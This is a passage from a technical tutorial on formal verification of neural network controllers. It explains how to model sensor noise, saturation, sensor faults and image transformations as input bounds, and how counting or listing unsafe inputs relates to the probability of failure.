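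The last column shows that a fairly small widening of the box is enough if the errors are normal. Independence matters less, because the chance that at least one of n readings falls outside is at most n times 0.27% even if the errors depend on one another. All seven readings therefore stay inside at least 98.1% of the time, and all hundred at least 73%.

The shape of the distribution matters far more. If the engineer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the engineer can guarantee only that a reading stays within three standard deviations at least 8/9 of the time. For all seven readings to stay within that range, the guarantee drops to 22%. Lidar errors can be far from normally distributed, since a beam may be accurate to a few millimetres on most surfaces but miss a pane of glass.

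The last row of the table describes a parking system that Bellotti, Berta and colleagues tested in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*. Its network receives 305 lidar distances, 61 from each of the last five scans, and some signals from the car. The team took three risky moments from successful simulated runs and specified two unwanted outputs for each, such as nearly full throttle with a sharp left turn between two parked cars. Marabou returned UNSAT for all six queries on the clean readings.

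Bellotti and colleagues then generated 1,000 randomly noisy versions of the lidar readings at each noise level and ran Marabou on every one. For the sharp left turn, the unwanted output appeared in up to 11% of cases. With stronger noise, the car stayed still more often, which they consider safe because the car can then prompt the driver to take over.

These tests are useful, but they prove nothing about a range of errors, because each query covered a single noisy input. Running the network once on that input would have answered the query. Bellotti and colleagues leave ranges of inputs to future work. The added noise could also push a reading outside the −1 to 1 range used in training, and the car stood still more often when this happened. If the real system clips readings to that range, the car would stand still less often in practice.

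### Rounding, saturation and failed sensors

Other errors come from how a sensor works or fails. L and U are the smallest and largest values the sensor can output.

| Error or fault | What the network receives | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to steps of q | a value within q/2 of r_i | widen the box by q/2 |
| Saturation | r_i, cut off at L and U | up to two extra ReLUs per reading |
| Stuck sensor | a constant c, whatever r_i is | fix x_i at c, or allow L to U if c is unknown |
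| Lidar beam with no return | often U | add a second box with x_i = U |

**Rounding.** The widened box also contains values between the sensor's steps, which the sensor never reports. An UNSAT answer remains valid, but after a SAT answer the engineer should round the counterexample to the nearest possible reading that satisfies P and run the network on that reading.

Coarse rounding can make a verifier unnecessary by leaving few enough inputs to test them all. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk on certifying neural networks for aircraft, Cofer (2023) lists deliberate rounding of the inputs as an option for simple systems. If both distances in the toy example came in whole millimetres, the box would contain 51 × 801 = 40,851 inputs, which a computer could test quickly. The Turtlebot's seven beams would allow about 10^19 combinations, too many to test.

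**Saturation.** The Turtlebot caps its readings at one metre, so a beam that travels further still reads 1. The capped reading is min(r, 1), which equals 1 − ReLU(1 − r), so one extra ReLU describes it exactly. Measurement error enters before the cap, so the reading with error is min(r + e, 1) and can never be 1.01. The upper limit on s in the widened toy query should therefore go back to 1.

The engineer needs seven preconditions if any one of seven beams may be stuck, and 21 if any two may be stuck, one for each pair. In the toy network, suppose the side sensor is stuck at 0.1 while an obstacle is 0.16 metres ahead. Both ReLUs are inactive, so y = 0 and the robot goes forward. Retraining could fix this, because the front reading still shows the obstacle.

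If the front sensor is stuck at one metre, the network receives the same input as it would in an open corridor, where it should go forward, so retraining cannot solve the problem. A SAT answer in this case shows that the inputs contain too little information to tell the two situations apart. The robot needs another sensor or a separate check that detects the fault.

**A lost beam.** Glass or a very dark surface may return too little light for the lidar to detect. Many devices then report their maximum range, but some report zero or a special code, so it is worth checking what a given device does. If it reports the maximum, the reading for an obstacle 0.16 metres ahead can be either about 0.16 or 1. The precondition needs two boxes joined by "or", one for each case. A single interval from 0.135 to 1 would cover both, but it would also require the robot to turn at every reading in between.

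If the network has only the front beam, the lost-beam query has the same problem as the stuck front sensor. Neighbouring beams can help. For a flat wall 0.16 metres ahead, the beams 30° to either side read about 0.185, since 0.16/cos 30° ≈ 0.185. A network could learn to turn when it gets those two readings and a front reading of 1, and a verifier could prove that it does. But the side beams miss a table leg that fits between them.

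### A network that estimates remaining equipment life

Many industrial networks receive a window of past measurements, so the engineer has to decide how an error behaves over time as well as across sensors. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, built such a network to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, and used it as a test case in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the project's 2023 report, the estimates support maintenance on the ground.

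The annual verification competition uses three versions of the network, with 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

- **Noise.** Between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must not change too much.
- **Degradation.** The measurements shift in one direction by 5% to 20%, and the estimate must move the right way.
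- **Expected range.** If the inputs lie within given ranges, the estimate must lie within a given range too.

Degradation is normally a property of two runs, because it compares the estimate before the shift with the estimate after it. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, avoid comparing two runs by checking such properties around points from the test data. Suppose the network estimates 120 hours for a recorded window x0. That estimate is now a constant, so the query concerns a single run. If higher vibration means a more worn bearing, P allows the vibration values to rise by up to 20%, and Q is N(x) > 120.

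With this simplification, UNSAT shows that no shifted window gets a longer estimate than x0, but it does not compare two shifted windows with each other or cover the windows between test points. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to show how well the local checks represent the global property.

In the 2026 competition, seven tools decided all 62 queries, with 45 UNSAT and 17 SAT. This is a good result for networks with hundreds of inputs. The 17 counterexamples are not a 27% failure rate, because the benchmark varies the size of the changes by design, and a 40% change in several measurements might be a real sign of wear that should alter the estimate.

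The noise queries are also narrow. Sixteen inputs are at most 4% of the window, so a proof does not cover a sensor that is noisy at every time step or has a bias that lasts for the whole window.

The names of the properties are also used inconsistently. Cofer uses "stability" for small changes around the training data and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operating range, while the competition uses "robustness" for small changes around a point. A proof of robustness in the competition's sense therefore doesn't show that a network meets a robustness requirement in Cofer's sense.

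*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) classifies noise more systematically, by whether it affects one sensor or several and whether it affects a single time step or all of them. One test case estimates the remaining life of aircraft engines from windows of 30 time steps, and an estimate is acceptable if it is within 10 of the true value. The study checks 100 consecutive windows and reports the percentage it can prove robust.

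For one sensor with noise at all 30 steps, the box has 30 independent variables. It contains a constant bias, but also readings that swing between the extremes from one step to the next. A constant bias, x_t = r_t + b, needs one variable. A steady drift, x_t = r_t + b + ct, where t is the time step, needs two. A sensor stuck for the whole window, x_t = c, needs one. These models are linear and have far fewer dimensions than the full box, so they should usually be easier to verify, and a counterexample is easier to interpret.

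EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess the stability and robustness of such networks, but that the tools need to scale better. The summary lists high-dimensional models as the next problem. Networks that take camera images as input are an example.

### Brightness and contrast

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) observes that most verification methods for images model noise in individual pixels. Such noise can represent sensor error, but not changes in properties such as brightness, colour saturation and scale.

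A toy detector takes two pixel values, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The first, x1 = 0.8, shows a painted line on a runway, and the second, x2 = 0.5, shows the tarmac beside it. The detector computes y = x1 − x2 − 0.15 and reports a line if y is above zero. On this image, y = 0.15.

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the detector still works when the whole image becomes up to 0.1 brighter or darker. A box that lets each pixel vary by 0.1 contains every such image, but it also contains x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.6, where y = −0.05 and the detector misses the line. A uniform change in brightness cannot produce this input, because the line would have to get darker while the tarmac gets lighter. For a full image, the box also contains every other pattern of changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, including speckles designed to fool the network.

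The remedy is to bound the physical change instead of the pixels. With a contrast factor α and a brightness shift β, each pixel becomes

x'_i = αx_i + β.

The original image x is fixed, so α and β are the only variables and the formula is linear in them. The engineer places it in front of the network as an extra layer. If the network's first layer computes Wx + c, the combined layer computes

α(Wx) + β(W1) + c,

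where 1 stands for a list of ones. Wx and W1 are constants that the engineer can calculate beforehand. A network with 150,528 inputs, such as VGGNet-16, becomes a network with two.

For the line detector, β cancels out, leaving y = 0.3α − 0.15. With α between 0.8 and 1.2, y is at least 0.09, so the query is UNSAT for any shift in brightness. If α falls to 0.5, as it might in fog, y reaches zero and the detector misses the line.

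This formula leaves out saturation, since no pixel can be brighter than 1. Suppose the image becomes 0.4 brighter with the contrast unchanged. The tarmac rises to 0.9, but the line stops at 1 instead of reaching 1.2. The difference shrinks to 0.1, y falls to −0.05, and the detector misses the line. Without the cut-off, the query would be UNSAT for every possible β, which would be a false proof about the camera. With z = αx_i + β, the cut-off is

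ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

This adds two ReLUs per pixel, but they are stable for any pixel that stays away from pure black and pure white.

The same idea works for uneven lighting. Replacing β with β0 + β1u + β2v, where u and v are the pixel's position, describes a gradual change across the image. The formula is still linear because u and v are constants for each pixel. VeriNetBF, which Bellotti and colleagues list among related tools, verifies image classifiers under intensity changes.

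Such a query covers one recorded scene under many lighting conditions. Each scene needs its own query, so an engineer would normally run one for every image in a test set and report the percentage of images with a proof.

### Rotation, blur and camera movement

Rotation is harder because a pixel's value does not change linearly with the angle. To rotate an image, a program finds the point in the original that corresponds to each new pixel. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the pixels around it.

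For example, a pixel might lie ten columns to the right of the centre of an image whose brightness changes only from row to row. The pixel's row has brightness 0.2 and the next row has 0.8. Rotating the image by an angle φ moves the corresponding point by 10 sin φ rows, so the pixel's new brightness is 0.2 + 6 sin φ. This brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.723 as φ goes from 0° to 5°. A pixel box would allow any value in that range at any angle.

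Two straight lines describe the change much more tightly. For every angle between 0° and 5°,

0.2 + 0.1045φ ≤ x' ≤ 0.2 + 0.1045φ + 0.001,

with φ in degrees. Once the angle is known, the pixel can vary by only 0.001 instead of 0.523. The engineer can therefore write x' = 0.2 + 0.1045φ + e, with e between 0 and 0.001. This has the same form as a lidar bias with a small independent error, except that the shared variable φ has a different effect on each pixel.

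For other pixels, the curve can bend sharply when the corresponding point passes from one pair of rows to another, and the two lines have to be further apart. Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces brings them closer together. The curve must stay between the lines at every angle, so a program that fits them to a sample of angles then has to move them outwards by a margin based on how fast the curve can change between samples.

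Blur is easier if its shape is known. Let B(x) be the image after the strongest blur that the engineer wants to cover. Mixing the two images,

x' = (1 − t)x + tB(x),

gives a range of weaker blurs that is linear in t. If B lowers the line pixel from 0.8 to 0.6 and leaves the tarmac at 0.5, the detector's output is y = 0.15 − 0.2t, so it misses the line once t reaches 0.75.

A mixture of a sharp and a blurred image only approximates a lens going out of focus. For a closer model, the engineer can let the width of the blur vary and enclose the curve of each pixel's value between two lines, as with rotation. The engineer can also treat the weights used to average neighboring pixels as nonnegative variables that add up to 1. This covers every blur of a given size, including motion blur in any direction, but needs more variables.

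Moving the camera changes the image in a more complicated way, because near objects shift more than distant ones. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark accounts for this by projecting a dense three-dimensional scan of a room from slightly different camera positions. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the whole movement and gives the verifier those limits as a box. The networks' task is to recognise which of 20 kinds of object the image shows.

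This is sound if the limits cover the whole movement, but the box does not capture that one number, the camera's position, determines all 5,376 pixel values. The movements in the benchmark are tiny, such as 0.01 mm forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025°. A camera on a moving robot will shake much more, so the benchmark tests verification methods but gives little evidence of whether a real robot would recognise the objects.

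### A generated image in front of the taxiing network

Brightness and rotation formulas start from a recorded image. To cover a whole situation, such as an aircraft anywhere on a runway, an engineer needs a model that produces the image from the aircraft's position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a neural network to do this. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.)

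The controller steers a Cessna 208B taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the right wing. A network receives a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The controller then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The image model is a generative adversarial network, which has two networks trained against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. The training data were 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, taken along a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator receives p, θ and two numbers, z1 and z2, which stand for whatever else changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

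Most verifiers at the time needed plain ReLU layers, so Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a simpler generator, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the original. They then connected its output to the input of the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and an engineer can write a precondition such as "between 2 and 3 metres from the centre line" directly as limits on p.

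They divided the range of p and θ into 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over every p and θ in the cell and every allowed z1 and z2. They combined these ranges with a model of the aircraft's motion to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small.

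The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. At first z1 and z2 could range from −1 to 1, but the generator often produced unrealistic images near the edges of that range. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore reduced the range to −0.8 to 0.8, which removed 36% of the possible pairs. The cut is reasonable if the discarded images could never occur, but some of them may have been the closest match to a real view.

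To check for this, they measured how far each training image was from the nearest image that the generator could produce. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black. The reduced range did not make the match significantly worse, and for the generator they used, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. A generator trained in a different way missed large parts of the dashed centre line and scored worse on this measure, as it should have.

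That is good evidence that the generator covers its training data, though it has not been tested on new images. All the images came from one stretch of one simulated runway, and other weather and times of day remain future work. The preprocessing shifts every image to an average brightness of 0.5, so it cancels a uniform brightening β unless some pixels saturate, but it does not cancel a loss of contrast.

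A real image will also almost never match a generated one exactly. As with the lidar, the remedy is to add a small independent error to each pixel of the generated image. The precondition then covers everything close to the generator's images, but this adds 128 variables. Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of variation in future work.

The images were made small so that the verifier could handle them. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original camera images had 200 × 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 values. The proof applies to a controller that receives the reduced image, so the aircraft's system must include the program that shrinks the camera images, and that program needs checking too.

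Verifiers can now handle larger generators. One benchmark in the 2026 competition has eight networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, which generate images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. Each generator produces an image of another vehicle, seen from a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The inputs are the requested distance and four numbers for the surroundings, each within a small range. The property to verify is that the estimate stays within a slightly larger range around the requested distance.

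The best tools decided 20 of the 21 queries, and 12 of those were SAT. A counterexample here may mean that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance, or that the second network misjudged a correct image. The same ambiguity applies to any controller verified behind a generator. Before attributing the error to the controller, the engineer should check, with a simulator or a real camera, that the requested situation could look like the generated image.

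## When the bounds do not match the physical situation

Hand-written bounds can misdescribe a situation, just as a generator can. They may include sensor readings that the situation cannot produce, or exclude readings that it can.

If P allows inputs that cannot occur, an UNSAT answer still holds for every real reading in the box, but a SAT answer may rest on one of the impossible inputs. For example, with the upper limit on f raised to 0.21, the toy query has the counterexample f = 0.21, s = 0.2. Suppose the side sensor points 30° away from the front one, and the robot only meets single flat surfaces head-on. A surface wide enough to reach the side beam gives s = f/cos 30° ≈ 1.155f, and the side beam travels further if the surface is narrower. So s is always at least 1.15f, which is about 0.24 at f = 0.21. This counterexample therefore cannot occur, and retraining the network to remove it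 would be wasted effort.

If P leaves out readings that the sensor can produce, a SAT answer is still valid, but an UNSAT answer doesn't cover the missing readings. This mistake is more dangerous because the answer contains no sign of it.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will meet in operation, but concedes that this set usually has no precise definition. Bounds can admit meaningless values even for a yes-or-no input. If a network receives "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the bounds 0 to 1 also allow 0.5. The condition "x = 0 or x = 1" excludes those values, but each input specified this way doubles the number of cases to check.

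A contradiction in P makes a query UNSAT for any network, and comparing each variable's lower limit with its upper limit won't reveal every contradiction. Suppose the engineer means to add the rule s ≥ 1.15f to the toy query but swaps the variables and writes f ≥ 1.15s. Each line looks reasonable on its own, but since s is at least 0.2, f would have to be at least 0.23, which is above its upper limit of 0.21.

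Hardware engineers call such a result vacuous. *LASA* (2025) gives the example of the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds trivially in a system that never sends a request. A network query can be tested for this by deleting Q and running the verifier again. The answer should now be SAT, with any permitted input as the example. If P consists of several boxes joined by "or", each box needs its own test, because the combined test returns SAT even if only one box contains an input.

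### The Turtlebot's bounds and a flat wall

Amir and colleagues wanted to find cases where the robot faces an obstacle and drives forward even though at least one other direction is free. Their bounds are stricter than this because they require all six other beams to read at least 0.2 m, and a plain wall can break this condition.

Assume that the beams are straight lines from a single point, exactly 30° apart, that the readings are exact, and that the robot squarely faces a wide, flat, upright wall at distance d. The beams next to the front one then give readings of d/cos 30°, and the next pair give 2d. The outermost pair run parallel to the wall, so they give the maximum reading of 1 m.

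| Distance to wall | Adjacent beams | Next pair | Inside the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.140 m | 0.162 m | 0.280 m | no |
| 0.160 m | 0.185 m | 0.320 m | no |
| 0.180 m | 0.208 m | 0.360 m | yes |

The adjacent beams reach 0.2 m only when d is at least 0.2 × cos 30° ≈ 0.173 m. The front beam's range is 0.135 to 0.185 m, so the query covers a wall only in the farthest 1.2 cm of that range. In the nearer 3.8 cm, the query could return UNSAT even for a policy that drives straight at the wall. The robot would have an alternative to driving forward at those distances, because it turns on the spot and the beams at 60° and 90° show free space.

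The gap is wider for walls at an angle. If the wall is rotated by an angle α from head-on, the shorter of the two adjacent readings is

front reading / (cos 30° + sin 30° · tan α).

When the front beam reads at most 0.185 m, the neighbouring beam on the side where the wall is closer reads at least 0.2 m only if α is below about 6.7°. The queries for obstacles on the left and right cover walls within the same tolerance of squarely facing the left or right beam. Between about 7° and 23°, none of the three queries applies. At 15°, for example, the front beam and one neighbour can both read 0.16 m, but every query requires at least one of them to read 0.2 m or more.

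The box describes narrow obstacles well. A flat-fronted object centred on the front beam misses the adjacent beams if it is less than about 16 cm wide at 0.135 m, or about 21 cm wide at 0.185 m. Driving forward is clearly a mistake when the obstacle is a post or a small bin with space around it, so the bounds suit the study's aim of finding bad policies. But 28 policies passed all three collision queries, and this does not prove that they avoid walls.

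The study's figures also cast doubt on 0.135 m as the reading at contact, which the one-step collision arithmetic relies on. The robot measures 138 by 178 mm. If the lidar is at its centre, as described in the study, the front edge is only 6.9 cm away and the furthest corner 11.3 cm. Readings between 0.12 m, the sensor's minimum, and 0.135 m would then be possible but outside P. A step forward from 0.185 m would leave a gap of 6.6 cm, so some counterexamples would be near misses rather than collisions. The 0.135 m may include a safety margin, or the lidar may not be exactly at the centre. Pushing the robot against a wall and reading the front beam would give the actual reading at contact. The wall calculation would not change, because it uses only the readings.

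### An obstacle between two beams

At a range of 0.185 m, the ends of neighbouring beams are 2 × 0.185 × sin 15° ≈ 0.096 m apart, so a table leg 4 cm thick fits between them. A leg midway between the front beam and its neighbour is 4.8 cm from the robot's centre line. The robot extends 8.9 cm to each side of that line, so it would hit the leg if it drove forward.

This calculation treats the beams as having no width. Real beams have some width, but not enough to fill a gap of nearly 10 cm.

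The seven readings are the same with or without the leg, so no bound can include one situation and exclude the other. If the engineer required a turn for those readings, the robot would also have to turn in open space. An UNSAT answer therefore covers only obstacles that at least one beam detects.

The Turtlebot's lidar scans a full circle, but the network gets only seven distances. It would help if software gave the network the shortest distance in each 30° sector instead. If the lidar measures once per degree, the gap between beams at 0.185 m would shrink to about 3 mm, and the table leg would lower one of the inputs, so a bound could describe it. The policy would need retraining, and the robot might not go through some doorways because a door frame at the edge of the front sector would look like an obstacle straight ahead.

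### Constraints between inputs, and several boxes

An engineer can remove impossible combinations by adding constraints that link the inputs. In the toy query, the rule about flat surfaces is one more line:

```
(assert (>= X[1] (* 1.15 X[0])))
```

With f up to 0.21, the query is now UNSAT. If the first ReLU is active, y = 2f − 0.5, which is at most −0.08. If it is inactive, y = f − s, which is at most −0.026.

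For a wall at an unknown angle, the front reading x3 and its neighbours x2 and x4 satisfy the nonlinear equation 1/x2 + 1/x4 = √3/x3. Linear limits can still enclose the readings that satisfy it. For walls rotated by up to 5°, both neighbouring readings lie between 1.09 and 1.22 times the front reading. Such limits allow a few impossible scans, but far fewer than a box does.

According to *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), most verifiers assume that P is a list of linear constraints, so they allow rules like these. It is less certain whether file formats can express them. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express, but Roy and colleagues write that version 1.0 had the same arithmetic as version 2.0. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar and tools read it differently, so it is worth testing a tool on a small example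 first.

The extra constraints can also slow down bound propagation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that simple shapes such as a box need no separate optimisation over the inputs. If the input region has a slanted edge, the verifier has to either solve a small optimisation problem or ignore the edge.

For constraints that arise during the search, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) compromises by replacing the remaining region with the tightest box around it. In the toy query, the slanted edge only cuts off a corner, so at first the tightest box is still the original one. But if the verifier splits the box at f = 0.19, this replacement raises the lower limit on s in the upper part from 0.2 to 0.2185, and both parts are then UNSAT.

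Several boxes can express conditions that one box cannot. "At least one other direction is free" becomes six boxes joined by "or". In each box, a different beam reads at least 0.2 m and the other five read at least 0.135 m. This takes six queries, but Amir and colleagues report that their collision queries usually finished within seconds. The engineer can first try a single query, using one box in which all six beams start at 0.135 m. This box covers the other six and adds only the case where all six beams read less than 0.2 m. The engineer needs the six separate queries only if the verifier returns such a case.

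A set of small boxes can also approximate a curve. The engineer could divide the wall's distance and angle into ten ranges each and enclose the possible readings for every combination, which gives 100 boxes. Each further quantity multiplies the number of boxes, so this works for a wall but not for a furnished room. The boxes must leave no gaps between them.

### Checking the bounds against recordings and the device

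Recorded data can show that bounds are too narrow. The engineer drives the robot into the situation many times, confirms the situation without using the lidar, for example with a tape measure, and checks whether each scan satisfies P. One scan taken 15 cm from a wall would have shown that the bounds in the Turtlebot query were too narrow, because the adjacent beams would have read 0.173 m.

Recordings cannot prove that the bounds are wide enough. If none of n independent recordings falls outside P, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of such recordings would. For 1,000 recordings, that is 0.3%. The engineer should count separate approaches rather than individual scans, because neighbouring scans are nearly identical and a lidar that scans ten times a second produces 1,000 scans in under two minutes. The figure applies only to the kind of building where the engineer made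 the recordings.

Data are less useful for showing that bounds are too wide, because inputs in a part of the box with no recordings may be either impossible or just rare. Even a million scans leave most of a seven-dimensional box empty.

An engineer can confirm a counterexample's output by running the network on it, but checking that the input can occur requires building the scene in a simulator or in front of the robot. This is nearly always possible with lidar, because seven thin posts at the right distances can produce almost any seven readings. Therefore, few of the scans in the Turtlebot box are impossible, though many are very unlikely.

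If nobody can reproduce a counterexample, the engineer can exclude inputs of that kind and run the query again. This removes false alarms one group at a time, but each exclusion may also remove real inputs. A physical reason, such as the robot's width, is a better basis for an exclusion than a scan's odd appearance.

### Learned descriptions of plausible inputs

For inputs such as images, nobody can write down all the constraints that separate real ones from noise. The same problem affects test generators. Dola (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, found that three of them produced many invalid inputs, which made the tests look more thorough than they were. The paper used a generative model to filter out invalid tests, and verification can use a learned model in a similar way.

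*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) trained a flow model for this purpose. A flow model is a reversible network that turns points z from a simple distribution into realistic inputs x = F(z). Like the generator in the taxiing study, it produces inputs for a verifier, but it also gives the probability density of each input, so an engineer can restrict a query to, say, the most typical 99% of inputs.

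They designed the model to make this restriction simple to write. F is piecewise linear, so a ReLU verifier can handle it. It also stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the most typical inputs come from the most typical points z. If z has two coordinates that follow independent Laplace distributions (a sharp peak at zero with equal tails), 99% of points lie in the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 6.64, which four linear inequalities describe. The verifier searches this diamond, passing each point through F and then the network under test.

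In one experiment, the verifier looked for images that a digit classifier labelled 0 or 9 with low confidence. It returned meaningless noise without the flow model, whereas the counterexamples it found with the model came from the typical part of the data and revealed more about the classifier's weaknesses.

The proof now depends on a second network, the flow model, which nobody has verified. If the flow model gives low density to a real input, the query excludes that input and an UNSAT result does not cover it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which also uses generative models to write specifications, accepts this limitation and proposes that people check both the model and the counterexamples. It notes that specifications in formal verification often fail to match reality anyway.

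That is true, but a wrong limit on a lidar reading is much easier to spot than a gap in a learned distribution. A 99% restriction also discards the least typical inputs by design, and these are likely to include unusual obstacles. Learned descriptions seem better suited to finding realistic faults than to proving safety.

### Counting the unsafe inputs

Even with good bounds, a SAT answer gives only one unsafe input. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the problem of counting them all. Let

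Γ = {x : P(x) and Q(N(x))}

be the set of inputs that satisfy the query. The problem is to compute the size of Γ. Dividing it by the number of inputs that satisfy P gives the violation rate. Counting requires a finite set, so they round the inputs to a fixed number of decimals. For continuous inputs, volume takes the place of the count.

In the toy query with f up to 0.21 and without the extra rule, the network goes forward exactly when f ≥ s. These inputs form a right triangle with two sides of 0.01, so its area is 0.00005. The whole box has an area of 0.075 × 0.8 = 0.06, so the violation rate is 1 in 1,200, or 0.083%.

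The counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that ask how many solutions exist when each solution is quick to check. It is this hard because the construction that turned 3-SAT into a network matches each 3-SAT solution to exactly one input that satisfies the query, so counting those inputs would also count the 3-SAT solutions.

The exact algorithm runs two queries on each box, one with Q and one with its negation. The whole box is safe if the first query is UNSAT and unsafe if the second is. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the queries on each half. This took more than three hours for small networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and it did not finish in 24 hours with five inputs.

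Marzari, Corsi and colleagues therefore propose an estimation method called CountingProVe. In each round, it repeatedly cuts the box in two, with roughly half of the known violations on each side, and keeps one side at random. It counts the violations in the remaining piece exactly, scales the count up to the full box, and divides the result by 2^β. The average over many rounds is then 2^−β times the true rate, however unevenly the cuts divide the violations. By Markov's inequality, the estimate from a single round exceeds the true rate with a probability of at most 2^−β.

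With the study's setting of β = 0.02, that probability is 98.6%, so a single round guarantees almost nothing. But the method runs 350 rounds and keeps the smallest result as the lower limit. This limit is too high only if every round's result was too high, which has a probability of at most 0.8%. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper limit. Since either limit could be wrong, both hold with a probability of at least 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% the study reports.

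On ACAS Xu, CountingProVe took about four hours per network. For property 2, it bounded the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% for N2,7, and between 0.45% and 5.01% for N2,1. These intervals overlap too much to rank the two networks. Property 2 is the one whose violations Katz and colleagues reported as acceptable, so a high violation rate here is weak evidence of danger.

### Listing the unsafe inputs

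Computing the set Γ itself, instead of only counting its members, shows where the unsafe inputs are. This problem is called AllDNN-Verification, or finding the preimage of an output. An engineer could use the set to choose new training examples or to build a shield like the indoor robot's. Computing Γ exactly is #P-hard, and the set may consist of a huge number of pieces.

Practical methods look for a set of boxes that covers most of Γ. PREMAP uses sound relaxations, so every point in its boxes belongs to Γ. RF-ProVe, introduced by Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, allows a small error instead. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and the method keeps those in which every sampled point belongs to Γ.

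It then tests the boxes with fresh random points. If less than 99.5% of a box belongs to Γ, the chance that n points all do is below 0.995^n, which falls under 0.1% at n = 1,379. A box that passes is therefore at least 99.5% correct with 99.9% confidence. That confidence applies to one box at a time, and extending it to a thousand candidates together would require 2,757 points per box, which still takes little compute. A more serious weakness is that the method skips the test for boxes that already hold enough training points, even though the trees chose those boxes because the points in them fitted.

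The table compares the methods on VCAS, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and on DubinsRejoin, a harder control task. The goal was to cover 90% of Γ.

| Method | VCAS: boxes | VCAS: time | DubinsRejoin: boxes | DubinsRejoin: coverage | DubinsRejoin: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 | 6,352 s | – | – | – |
| PREMAP (sound) | 15 | 12.8 s | 1,002 | 78.7% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe (sampling) | 122 | 0.65 s | 4,929 | 85.0% | 260 s |
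| RF-ProVe (sampling) | 15 | 0.3 s | 136 | 90.1% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe's measured error was 0.06% on VCAS and 0.3% on DubinsRejoin. PREMAP had no error but missed the coverage goal on the harder task.

If an engineer lists boxes that cover 90% of the unsafe inputs, a shield that acts only inside those boxes misses the other 10%. Listing the safe inputs and overriding the network everywhere else is safer, though it causes some needless interventions. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) repeatedly shrinks the input region while keeping every unsafe input inside, so everything it removes is proven safe.

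*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also uses such lists, in approximate form, to train a network to certify safety. The lists supply unsafe regions, whereas a gradient attack would supply single points.

### Why a share of the box is not a probability

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues write that one can read the violation rate as the probability of violating the property. This is right if inputs are equally likely to come from anywhere in the box. In general, if p(x) is the probability density of the inputs that the device meets while P holds, the probability of a violation is

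∫_Γ p(x) dx,

which equals the share of the volume only when p is constant over the box.

In the toy query, the violation rate was 0.083%. If the robot meets only flat surfaces head-on, it never enters the triangle where f ≥ s, so the probability of a violation is zero. If it often drives into tight corners with about 20 cm free on both sides, the probability could be many times higher than in the toy query.

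The share also depends on choices unrelated to safety. If the side sensor had a range of 3 m and the engineer raised the upper limit on s to match, the share would fall to 0.024%. If the network received 1/f and 1/s instead of the distances, the same triangle of situations would fill 0.27% of the box.

Volume is an equally misleading measure of how much the bounds leave out. The Turtlebot's forward-collision box has 63% of the volume of the six boxes that express "at least one other direction is free", but it covers only 24% of the range of distances to a head-on wall.

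Some methods compute a real probability if someone supplies the input distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability of safe output when the inputs follow a normal distribution. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) derives sound limits when the engineer knows only roughly how the inputs depend on one another. That assumption is more realistic for neighbouring lidar beams, but the paper leaves a working program to future research. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which estimates how often a compiler changes a network's predictions, states that each guarantee applies only to the chosen distribution.

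For a robot, that distribution also depends on the policy. If the policy turns the robot 88 cm before an obstacle, the front reading will rarely fall below 0.185 m, whereas a policy that lets the robot get closer may produce such a reading every few minutes. An engineer who retrains the policy therefore has to measure the distribution again.

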